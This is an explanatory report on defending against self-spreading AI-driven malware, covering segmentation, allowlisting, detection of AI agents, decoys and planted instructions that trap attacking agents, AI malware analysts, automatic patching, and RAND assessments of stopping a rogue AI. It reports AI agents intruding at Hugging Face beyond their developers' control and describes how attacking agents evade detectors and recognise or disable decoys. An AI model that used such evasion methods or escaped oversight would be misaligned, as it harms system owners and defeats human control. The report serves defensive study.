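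The theorem assumes that a worm attacks faster when it can reach more machines. That assumption fits a worm like Slammer. A worm that needs hours of reasoning for each target may attack at the same pace whether it can reach 20 machines or 1,000. Segmentation would then hardly change R at first, but it would still limit how far the worm could spread.

How well this works depends on how many attacks cross from one segment to another. Suppose the imaginary worm, with its R of 4, infects all 20 machines in a segment. Before defenders remove them, the 20 copies make 200 attacks, 80 of which would succeed. If more than one attack in 80 reaches another segment, each infected segment infects more than one other on average, and the outbreak keeps growing. With segments of five machines, the limit rises to one in 20.

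Reinfection makes this harder because the worm could persist in a segment of 20 machines, with about 15 infected at any time. Even if only one attack in 1,000 crossed the boundary, the worm would break into another segment about every 12 weeks. Defenders could prevent this by disconnecting all 20 machines and cleaning them together, much as Cohen suggested, while the other 980 kept working. On a flat network, they might have to disconnect every machine.

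Zero trust lowers a different term in the formula, the chance that an attack succeeds. A stolen password may be useless if the system also checks which machine the request comes from and whether the user normally needs access. But a check can only enforce the permissions that someone has set. The agents at Hugging Face used the key of a shared account that had far too many permissions, so checking only that key at every request would still have let them in.

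Guan and colleagues recommend both practices against worms like theirs, along with installing less software on each machine so that there are fewer flaws to exploit. They didn't test how much any of these measures would help, so the advice rests on the general argument about lateral movement. The experiment would be worth repeating with the same machines divided into segments, since a worm that could reason might look for the few machines that connect the segments.

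How much disruption containment causes depends on what else uses the routes that defenders close. Slammer was easy to filter because it used a network port that few important services needed, so almost all the blocked traffic came from the worm. Moore, Paxson and colleagues warn that if it had used the port for web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. An intruder who uses ordinary administrative tools is always harder to block, because administrators need the same connections. Someone has to work out which connections each machine needs and keep the rules up to date. Rules that are too strict interrupt people's work, and the exceptions that staff then add may reconnect the segments.

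Some limits on sharing barely inconvenience users, though. In 1984 Cohen measured sharing on Unix systems and found that a few users accounted for most of it. On one system, a virus that started in one of five system accounts would have spread to an average of 160 users within about a minute of their logging in. From an ordinary user's account, it would have reached 24 users in ten hours. Administrators increased the risk by running other people's programs from their powerful accounts, often as soon as the programs were announced. Cohen advised them to use separate accounts for everyday work, and estimated that simple changes like this would slow an attack by several orders of magnitude without taking away anything users needed.

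## Trials of defences that do not depend on recognising code

Five defences could still work if no two copies of a worm looked alike: allowlisting, monitoring behaviour, setting decoys, using AI models to examine unknown files, and repairing flaws before an attacker uses them. Allowlisting lets only approved programs run. This removes most of the freedom to run anything one receives as a program, which was one of Cohen's conditions for a virus to reach a whole system. The evidence for the five defences is uneven, and few trials included an opponent that knew about the defence and could change its approach.

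### Allowlisting and the tools it has to allow

An allowlist can identify an approved program by its fingerprint, its publisher's digital signature or the folder it is in. Malware that changes one byte of itself no longer matches its fingerprint on a list of known malware, but the change won't make it match the fingerprint of an approved program. A fingerprint-based allowlist would therefore treat a worm that rewrote itself for every machine as unapproved on each one.

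Allowlisting needs upkeep because every software update changes the fingerprints, so someone has to approve the new version before it can run. Approving everything with a valid signature saves work but also lets in malicious apps that have one, such as Recipe Lister, which Unit 42 found in more than 50 organisations. Allowlisting works well on cash machines and factory controllers, which run the same few programs for years, but poorly on a programmer's computer, which builds new programs all day.

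Even a strict list has to allow some tools that an intruder could use, such as the Windows command line and the programs administrators use to manage machines remotely. The list controls which programs run, but not who uses them or why. A list of allowed fingerprints would have stopped PROMPTSTEAL, the document-stealing program that posed as an image generator, before it started. It would not have stopped a person with a stolen password from running the same commands by hand, because most Windows machines must allow the program that runs them.

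In a small-scale trial of AI assistants by Zhang and colleagues, restricting the assistants' commands stopped the planted tasks, but the worm's text still spread in ordinary messages that the restriction allowed.

A worm with fixed instructions fails if the allowlist omits a program it relies on, but self-directed malware could check which programs are allowed and plan an attack using those. An allowlist would probably have blocked the ready-made tools that the Toronto worm used to copy itself, but Guan and colleagues didn't test one, so it is unclear how often their model would have found a substitute. Administrators can leave such malware fewer options by removing tools that a machine's users don't need and limiting which accounts can run the rest.

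### From a "sense of self" to spotting AI agents

If an intruder uses only approved programs, defenders have to judge what it does with them. In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and three colleagues proposed a way to do this in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They took the idea from the immune system, which attacks what it does not recognise as part of the body. Running programs make system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or starting another program. The researchers recorded short sequences of the calls that programs such as the email program sendmail made in normal use, then compared later activity with that record. Break-ins produced sequences that were not in the record, so the method could detect an attack nobody had seen before.

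Wagner and Soto showed in 2002 that an attacker who knew the recorded sequences could arrange an attack to resemble them. At the time, a person had to work this out in advance. A model might do so during the attack, but only if it could find out what the detector classified as normal.

IBM used the same biological comparison for its digital immune system in the late 1990s. When a customer's machine detected suspicious activity, it sent a sample to a central laboratory. Software there let the virus infect decoy programs, extracted a signature and sent it back, usually without waiting for a human analyst. This made the antivirus cycle much faster, but the system still relied on signatures.

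Recent research has tested whether AI agents can be detected from their activity. Websites have long tried to separate people from bots, but *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that agents do not fit well into either group. Three standard classifiers mistook between 30.0% and 39.1% of AI agents for people. The researchers' own method detected every agent, even when the agents replayed real people's mouse movements. It worked because the software that controls the browser delivers clicks through program commands, which leave a trace that a physical mouse does not.

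The 100% result is less reliable than it suggests, because the researchers chose the five levels of disguise and the agents did not look for others. An agent that controlled the browser in some other way might not leave the trace.

The model's own patterns of behaviour may be harder to hide. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues used a browsing agent's actions on the page to identify which of 14 models was running it. They scored up to 96% on a measure that combines missed and mistaken identifications and weights each model equally.

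A defender who finds an agent still doesn't know whether it is an intruder, because many employees now use agents for their work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a "behavioural twin", a harmless program that runs the same script as an AI agent and makes the same pattern of connections. A detector that looks only at behaviour must flag both or neither. The detector in that study flags only the agent, because it also checks whether the program contacts a known AI service and starts a command line. That check would miss a worm whose model ran on another captured machine, since the worm would have no reason to contact a known service.

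The study also points out that an employee's agent does what the employee asked, with the employee's permissions. It is therefore useful to check whether the company has authorised the agent. Companies that keep a list of approved agents can treat any other agent as suspicious. This is a form of allowlisting and has the same weakness, because an intruder could take over an approved agent.

### Ten attacks in a million events

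Behavioural detectors can also produce mostly false alarms, even when their error rate is very low, because attacks are rare. This problem arises whether or not the attacker is intelligent.

Suppose a company's machines record a million events a day, ten of which are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about ten true alarms (0.99 × 10) and about a thousand false ones (0.001 × 999,990) each day, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people.

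| Malicious events caught | Harmless events flagged | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Catching every attack barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Cutting false positives to a hundredth of their previous level makes almost half the alarms real, even if the detector then misses one attack in ten. A vendor may therefore reasonably accept a detector that misses more attacks if it raises far fewer false alarms.

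Defenders can also look at alarms together. If the company has 1,000 machines, each has about one false alarm a day on average. If these occurred at random, the chance of a given machine having ten or more in a day would be about one in nine million, so ten malicious events on the same machine would stand out. In practice, false alarms are not random, since one new piece of software can set off hundreds, but looking at alarms together still helps. Hugging Face detected its intruders from a combination of alerts.

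An intelligent worm could respond by doing less on each machine. If the ten malicious events happened on ten different machines, they would be lost among the thousand false alarms. The worm would spread more slowly, which would give defenders more time. But the epidemic models show that a slow worm that survives longer can infect just as many machines.

### Decoys and planted passwords

Decoys largely avoid this problem because ordinary users have no reason to touch them. A honeytoken is a fake password or key that nobody uses for real work, so an attempt to log in with it almost always comes from an intruder. (A curious employee or the company's own security scanner may occasionally set it off.)

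If a tenth of the passwords an intruder can find are fake and it tries 20, choosing each independently, its chance of avoiding every fake is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If it recognised and skipped four in five of the fakes, that chance would rise to 64%. But a cautious intruder will probably skip some real passwords too. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, quotes OpenAI's advice after the Hugging Face attack that "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker".

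Honeytokens could be particularly useful against instances that cooperate. The Toronto worm's instances shared a password store, so one fake password in it could have exposed several of them on different machines. Instances might learn to test a password on one machine before sharing it, but the test would raise the alarm.

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) designed decoys specifically for language models, using misdirection to hide real systems, honeytokens to expose the attacker, and loops that exploit a model's limited memory. Other researchers have written decoy text that gives the attacking model instructions.

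### Planted instructions, which used to work

An attacking AI agent has to read whatever the target's machine sends back, so text from the target can manipulate it in the same way that a text-borne worm takes over an AI assistant. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used this weakness to look for AI attackers on the internet. They put decoy servers on ten addresses and hid requests in the text shown to visitors, such as a question that an ordinary attack script could not answer.

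A person could also follow the planted text, so the researchers timed the replies. Their own test agents typically took 1.7 seconds, much less than a person needs to read and type. Most ordinary bots were just as fast, so the researchers counted a visitor as an agent only if it replied quickly and also followed the planted text, which simple bots could not do.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and only eight possible AI agents. One visitor followed the text but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so it may well have been a person. Agents that ignored the text would not appear in the count. The trial shows that AI attackers were rare on such servers around the end of 2024, but it is a poor guide to late 2026.

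*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that used planted text to stop attacks. Mantis places a decoy service that is easy to break into next to the real one and waits until the attacking agent breaks into it, which is good evidence of hostile intent. It then adds an instruction to the decoy's reply. In one version, the instruction sends the agent into a fake file system with endless folders, where it keeps searching for nonexistent data. In the other, the instruction leads the agent to give the defender control of the attacker's machine.

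The researchers tested three attacking agents on three practice machines, with ten runs for each combination of settings. The agents captured their target in 134 of 150 runs (89%) without Mantis and in 11 of 450 (2.4%) with it. Agents that entered the endless folders never turned back, although a person would soon have given up.

The machines were deliberately very easy targets, so the agents needed only a few steps to win, which in some ways made the test harder for Mantis. But the models dated from 2024 and nobody had warned them about decoys. Pasquini and colleagues accept that attackers who know about Mantis could tell their agents to avoid it. Taking over the attacker's machine also raises legal problems, and if the attacker is a worm, that machine would often belong to another victim.

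Two years later, much of this advantage seems to have disappeared. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes inventors of both earlier systems, tested a well-known form of planted instruction that asked the attacking agent to name its model. No agent did so correctly in 30 runs with five newer models. Every agent whose reasoning the researchers assessed recognised the text as a trick, and 12 of 21 then described the whole machine as a trap because of it. The researchers tried only one published form of instruction, so a more careful one might work better, but a planted instruction now risks revealing the decoy.

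### Decoys that ask for ordinary work

The same team had more success with decoys that contained no instructions to the model. These decoy services hold something useful to the agent, such as passwords, and require ordinary paperwork before releasing it. One requires the visitor to name the model it uses and to write a log entry and a risk assessment. When this kind of form replaced the planted instruction, agents correctly named their model in 14 of 15 runs.

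On two such decoys, the researchers identified the correct model out of 15 in 90 to 92% of runs. They used the declared name if it seemed valid, and otherwise compared the model's writing with samples from known models. Defenders could use this method to tell whether two break-ins involved the same model, but it does not stop either break-in.

The researchers then told six models to give a false name. The accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%, but the accuracy of identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. The test was fairly favourable to the defenders, because they already had samples of each model's writing on the same decoy and the researchers didn't ask the agents to disguise their style. A model that imitated another model's style, or copied text from existing documents, might be harder to identify.

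In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used decoys to protect a real website. Before any attack, an AI model reads the site's source code, predicts where an attacker might strike and plans fake pages and passwords. During an attack, a router with fixed rules checks each visitor's requests. If a visitor interacts with a decoy or attacks a predicted weak point, the router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the site with its own fake secrets.

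The researchers set two attackers on websites with known flaws, without telling them what the flaws were. One was Claude Opus 4.8. The other was ARTEX, the framework that the FBI has warned about. Each attacked every site once without the decoys and once with them:

| Attacker and sites | Real site compromised, no decoys | Real site compromised, with decoys | Attack worked on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
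| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 sites | 26 | 5 | Not recorded for each run |
| ARTEX, same 40 sites | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new sites | 15 | 0 | 12 |

(Only 31 of the 40 runs in the middle row with decoys were valid, but ARTEX did not compromise the real site in any of the recorded invalid ones either.)

ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but on the copy. The router typically identified ARTEX within half a minute, after five or six requests. Across all the runs with decoys, including some with a more elaborate version of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it correctly called something else a decoy.

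The AI planner was less reliable than the results suggest. It named the vulnerable part of the site in only 22 of 39 plans. In the other cases, the defence worked because ARTEX touched a decoy or attacked another predicted weak point before it found the flaw. Roh and colleagues did not test a router that simply blocked the visitors it identified, so it isn't clear that sending them to a copy is better than blocking them.

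A worm might exploit a different weakness by switching between the addresses of the many machines it has infected. Each attacker in the trial kept one identity throughout, and the researchers note that an attacker who changed identity would start again as a new visitor. One instance of the worm could find out which pages lead to the copy so that another, on a different machine, could avoid them.

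Other designs leave the real way in open and rely on the agent choosing a decoy instead. Roh and colleagues report that one of these, AgentTrap, reduced attack success only from 95.8% to 79.2%. Another, *AgentSnare* (2026), creates new decoys as the agent explores, and its developers recorded no real compromise on 15 tasks.

Attackers that know about deception are harder to fool. Pasquini and colleagues cite tests in which Rouxii, an AI attack program, correctly recognised common decoys 97% of the time when its instructions included clues for spotting them, and 19% of the time when they did not. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro and Mongardini, 2026) also showed that an attacker can disable a decoy it has recognised or make it report false information. Defenders who rely on decoys therefore need to vary them and check that they still work.

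But a model that recognises a trap may still act on it. In *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the security company Horizon3.ai compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human security testers. The company concluded that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than on people. According to Roh and colleagues, the research behind that paper found that models kept acting on traps they had already identified, much as ARTEX did.

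### AI analysts for unknown files

Decoys do not show whether an unknown file that has just arrived on a machine is malicious. If automatic checks cannot classify such a file, a human analyst usually has to take it apart, and there are far more files than analysts. Microsoft's Project Ire gives this work to an AI agent. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025), a language model uses the same kinds of analysis tools as a human expert, gathers evidence about what the program does and reaches a verdict. It explains its reasoning in a report that a person can check.

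Precision and recall describe its performance. Precision is the share of the files it flags as malicious that really are, and recall is the share of all the malicious files that it flags. An analyst that flags only one file, correctly, has perfect precision but almost no recall, while one that flags every file has perfect recall but poor precision.

On public collections of Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows communicate with hardware, Project Ire had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83. In a more realistic test on about 4,000 files that Microsoft's automatic systems had failed to classify, its precision was 0.89 and its recall was 0.26, according to ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent*, so the agent missed about three-quarters of the malware. TechRadar's *Microsoft's new AI security tool can spot malware early* reports that the false positive rate in this test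 was 4% and that Microsoft called the overall performance "moderate".

Those three figures imply that roughly 2,200 of the 4,000 files were malicious. The agent would have flagged about 650 files, of which about 580 were malware and 70 were harmless. It was useful there because more than half of the files were malicious. If only one file in a thousand were malicious, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of less than 1%. Project Ire is therefore better suited to checking files that other methods have already marked as suspicious than to scanning every file on a computer.

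A Microsoft manager told Help Net Security that the *Project Ire* agent had contradicted human experts in several cases and turned out to be right. Microsoft also says the agent was the first analyst at the company, human or machine, to build a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking a particular piece of malware from an advanced attack group.

An AI analyst judges what a program can do, so rewriting the code without changing its purpose should help the attacker less than it does against a signature. But the analyst has to read material the attacker wrote, which may include text intended to mislead it, just as Mantis misled attacking agents. Talos already looks for such text in suspicious files. An attacker could also send the analyst large numbers of odd but harmless files to use up its time. Microsoft's tests used files that did not change in response to the verdicts, so they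 don't show how well Project Ire would detect malware that did. Project Ire would also have little to examine if an intruder used only a stolen password.

### Repairing flaws before anyone uses them

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. Each team built a system that searched real open-source programs into which the organisers had inserted new flaws. The teams could not intervene once they had started their systems (*PatchIsland*, 2026). To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it.

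Results in the 2025 final were much better than in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of 70 inserted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). Patching took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

DARPA's written announcement gives higher shares, 86% found and 68% patched. The difference seems to come from counting. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* gives the number of challenges in the final as 63, and the 54 found and 43 patched are 86% and 68% of that. Counted the same way as the higher figures, the semifinal systems had found 37% and patched 25%.

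The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not inserted. They supplied patches for 11, all in Java programs, but for none of the six in C programs, where memory errors are common and often serious. This sample is small, but it suggests that success with inserted flaws may not carry over evenly to ordinary software.

After the final, DARPA offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source software and work with its maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 flaws by the time the programme ended in March 2026. *PatchIsland* describes a system that coordinates several AI agents to repair flaws continuously as automatic testing finds them. But *SoK* (2026), a detailed study of the competition, describes a persistent gap between what the techniques can do and how reliably whole systems perform.

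Even an intelligent worm cannot use a flaw that has been repaired, but repairing most flaws may not be enough to stop it. Suppose each machine has one flaw the worm can use, and automatic repair fixes it on 61% of machines, the share of inserted flaws repaired in the competition. If the imaginary worm with an R of 4 still spent time attacking the repaired machines, its R would fall to about 1.6, and the outbreak would keep growing. Defenders would have to repair three-quarters of the machines to bring R down to 1.

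The competition also measured how long it took to write a patch, but not how long owners took to install it. Until a new patch is installed, it can lead attackers to the flaw, as it did with exploit_agent. More patches would therefore give attackers more flaws to exploit unless owners also installed them faster.

Patches do not prevent a worm from using stolen passwords or accounts with too many permissions, so it could turn to those if the flaws it usually exploits had been repaired.

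### What an informed attacker could still do

Allowlists and patches do not have to be secret, because an attacker that knows exactly which programs a machine allows and which flaws its owner has fixed still cannot run other programs or exploit the fixed flaws. Knowing about decoys and behavioural rules helps an attacker more, though both can still force it to move slowly and give up some opportunities.

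| Defence | If the attacker knows about it | Hardest opponent in these trials |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlisting | Still blocks unapproved programs, but not misuse of approved ones | A text-borne worm that did not adapt to the restriction |
| Behavioural detection | The attacker can act less often or imitate normal work | AI agents that revised their attack programs after each alarm |
| Decoys | The attacker can avoid those it recognises | AI agents with instructions for spotting decoys or hiding their identity |
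| AI analysts | The attacker can try to mislead the model or overload it | Files that did not change |
| Automatic repair | Closed flaws stay closed, but others remain | No opponent, only flaws to find |

The trial by Yuan and colleagues is the best evidence about behavioural detection against an adaptive opponent, although the products they tested also used other checks. The decoy trials with forewarned agents are more recent, but none involved malware that spread between machines.

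The five defences could offset some of one another's weaknesses. Allowlisting and repair would leave an intruder with fewer options, mostly stolen passwords and approved tools, and fake passwords can catch it when it uses these. Defenders could also use an alarm from a fake password to decide which of a thousand doubtful alerts to read first, and an AI analyst could examine any unfamiliar files on the same machine.

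None of these trials tested the five defences together, so it is uncertain how much protection combining them would add. They might also fail together. An intruder with a powerful administrator's password might be able to add its own program to the allowlist, turn off the monitoring and look up which passwords are fake. Companies can reduce that risk by controlling each defence from a separate account and, as in the Toronto researchers' containment, from equipment that the intruder cannot reach.

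## Expert assessments: removing AI that has already spread widely

If self-directed software got past all these defences and ran on machines in many countries, defenders cleaning them one by one might never catch up, because the remaining copies could reinfect restored machines. Nobody has faced this situation, so nobody has measured how well any response would work. The evidence is expert judgement and role-play, most of it from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Such evidence can expose gaps in a plan but can't show how likely the plan is to succeed.

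Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three drastic responses: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and software that fights the rogue AI. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". He chose options that might work worldwide and that the United States might carry out quickly and alone. This ruled out more local measures, such as network segmentation or cutting the power to a data centre.

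Vermeer defines a rogue AI as a system that operates outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. He considers only the worst case, an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government and can keep running without people to maintain its hardware. Neither the Toronto worm nor OpenAI's agents came close to that.

### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces sudden voltages in wires and circuits below. The aim would be to destroy the electronics that the AI runs on, or the power grid that supplies them.

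At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. That would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components connected to it. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, which would reduce the induced voltage to 50 volts. Vermeer notes that large computing facilities, the most likely targets, may have this shielding simply because of how they are built.

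Each explosion would exceed three-quarters of full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

The plan depends on four assumptions:

1. The pulse would damage enough of the right equipment. Nobody can check this without setting one off.
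2. The United States would have enough suitable warheads and missiles.
3. The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. If the AI could restore itself from backups, people would have wrecked their own power and communications for little gain.
4. Other nuclear powers would not mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, and concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If defenders knew which data centres the AI was using, they could cut the power to those instead.

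### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would aim to stop copies of the AI from spreading further and coordinating with one another. Vermeer considers three methods, which governments could combine:

| Method | What it would require | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the routes that tell networks how to reach each other | Control of nearly all the largest network providers, many of them outside the United States | Smaller and private networks, through which an AI might set up its own routes |
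| Shutting down the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States | Most name lookups for about a day, and numerical addresses after that |
| Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Private links, satellites and connections within countries |

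Shutting down the root servers may be the most practical of the three, but it would probably hinder people more than software, which can store and use numerical addresses. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points, and a fast worm can keep spreading through small gaps, as in the simulations of worms like Code Red.

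Shutting down the internet would cause enormous collateral damage, because banks, emergency services, factories and armed forces all depend on it. Vermeer also points out that a shutdown would contain the AI without removing it, and that people would have to organise the removal without the internet. Antivirus vendors could not send signatures or patches in the usual way.

A shutdown's effect would depend on where the AI's model was running. An instance that sent its queries to a model in another country would lose the ability to plan. One that used a model on the same machine, or elsewhere in the same building, could keep attacking whatever it could still reach.

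### Software that fights the intruder

Vermeer's third option comes in two forms. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines the rogue AI was using and use up their computing power on useless calculations. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI. Both would have to get into machines the rogue AI controlled, so they might fail if it had patched the flaws it used to get in.

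Software of this kind would cause less damage than a pulse or a shutdown. It could also meet Cohen's condition that a removal program must spread faster than the virus. If it patched each machine as it cleaned it, it might give the lasting immunity that ends an outbreak. Vermeer judges this option more likely to work than the others, but calls it highly speculative.

A hunter would have to adapt as well as its target does, but restrictions that kept it under human control might make it too weak to win. Vermeer suspects that adaptability and human control may be incompatible. He sees one possible solution, since the hunter could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had only captured machines.

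Vermeer treats an off switch for digital vermin as desirable but optional, because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Without one, defenders who beat the rogue AI would still have a self-spreading program on the world's computers that they could not recall. Digital vermin would also be malware, since they would run without the owners' permission, so there would be good reason for security products to attack them.

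Something similar happened on a small scale in August 2003. A worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows when someone released a second worm, Welchia, that used the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch and then restarted the machine. To find new targets, it sent large numbers of pings, short messages that check whether a machine is active. According to Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, the security company Symantec reported that these pings caused "severe disruptions" inside large companies.

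Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia also brought web services on 50,000 US Navy and Marine Corps PCs almost to a standstill. An official quoted in Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) called it "an unintentional denial-of-service attack", meaning one that makes a system unusable by flooding it with traffic. The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch for safety and was preparing to install it that week, so Welchia was forcing a change that the network's administrators had deliberately delayed.

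The Navy contained Welchia within about a day, according to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003). But the idea of a helpful worm lost support. In *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, Weaver (2003) told fellow security specialists that the Navy's trouble should be the "final nail in the coffin" for the idea. Even so, someone released a second version of Welchia early in 2004. According to DShield's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML*, it could enter machines through two more flaws and also removed files left by another worm, MyDoom.

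Much of the harm came from Welchia's crude way of searching. A better design could have sent fewer pings, but it would then have spread more slowly and might have reached many computers too late to protect them from Blaster. Welchia was also easier to control than an adaptive hunter would be, because it followed a fixed script that analysts could read. Nobody could list in advance everything an adaptive hunter might try on a hospital's computers.

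### Four rehearsals of a crisis

RAND also tested how officials might respond to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had two hours to advise the president.

The four runs had 50 places in all. Current or former officials, including seven who had been senior decision-makers, filled 17 of them, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The mix varied a lot between runs. All 11 players in the last run had government experience, whereas nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts.

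In the first half, the players learned that a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks were being reported around the world. Nobody told them who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

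The players could not settle on a response in the first half because the right response depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

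They did identify some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of essential services and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. In the second half, they wanted to strike back at the AI but did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer later judged probably unworkable. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the government knew which those were or could coordinate with the companies that ran them. Some thought the public should help by destroying machines that might be dangerous, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

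The exercise withheld the culprit's identity for the first half, so attribution was bound to matter. Many players also thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but the designers had already decided how far the agents had spread. The findings are therefore better evidence of what officials would lack than of whether they would fail.

Real events support the point about attribution, however. OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion with its own agents. If the agents behind an attack ran on an open-weight model, investigators might recognise the model but still not know who launched the agents. The players wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and a private channel to China set up before any crisis. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) likewise recommends international coordination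 and rapid, flexible containment measures.

### Can defences be made strong enough?

If removal is unlikely to work, a lot depends on how much damage the AI could do while at large. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose, as a hypothesis to test, that good engineering could limit the damage even from an AI far more capable than any person. They reason that no amount of intelligence can overcome the limits of computation, information and physics.

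One of their examples is the one-time pad, a method of encryption that uses a random key as long as the message and never uses it again. Without the key, every message of that length is equally possible, so an attacker gains nothing by thinking harder. It could still steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over. Vermeer and Heitzenrater would therefore keep the key offline and require several people to approve its use. If each of three people had a 10% chance of giving in, and they decided independently, all three would give in only once in a thousand attempts. (The odds would be much worse if the same forged order could fool all three.)

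The reply, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, objects that people have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet malware, for example, reached computers with no internet connection. The reply adds that upgrades could take years, perhaps longer than AI developers would take to build such a system. It also lists many things that would need protection, from nuclear weapons and power stations to food, water and self-driving cars. It still argues that the work is worthwhile, partly because it would protect against any dangerous AI, whoever built it.

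The two sides disagree more about the scale of the job than about the mathematics. Stuxnet shows that disconnecting a computer is not enough to protect it, but not that a one-time pad can fail. A government could probably protect a few vital systems this way, but protecting every hospital and water company would be far harder. The Hugging Face intrusion supports the sceptics here, because the agents got much of their power from an old configuration mistake and did not need to break any encryption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should put avoiding disaster first, however AI develops.

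### Computing power, electricity and money

Self-directed software also needs hardware, electricity and some way to pay for them or steal them. A small model can meet these needs fairly easily. The Toronto worm's model fitted on one large GPU. If that GPU and its server used a kilowatt, each copy would need less power than an electric kettle, and the owner of the captured machine would pay the bill. Ten thousand copies would use ten megawatts, but spread across thousands of buildings. Defenders would be more likely to notice a GPU that was busy when nobody was using it than the extra electricity use.

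A more capable model may need many GPUs working together, which far fewer places have. The most dangerous software would then be the easiest to shut down, because investigators could focus on large data centres and cut their power or network connections. An AI that rented computing power would need money and an account, which the provider could close. It could avoid paying by using a stolen cloud account, but the victim might notice the charges.

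Vermeer assumed that the AI in his scenario could manage without human maintenance. Otherwise, these limits would weaken it too. Software cannot outlast people if it relies on them to run power stations and replace broken parts. But people could exploit that dependence only by switching off machines that they need themselves.

Some proposals would let people cut off the resources more selectively. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that blocks the passwords and keys an AI agent needs. This could stop an agent inside a company that uses the product, but not a worm on other people's machines. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips work only with a valid licence. Countries would have to agree to build this into all such chips, and it would do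 little about the millions already sold.

An AI is much easier to stop while it is still on its developer's servers. OpenAI's staff must now pause an agent's activity after a serious alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule might not have helped on 27 June, when staff had an innocent explanation for what the agents were doing. It also works only if the monitoring raises an alert. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring, the system caught 8 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and missed 20 every time.
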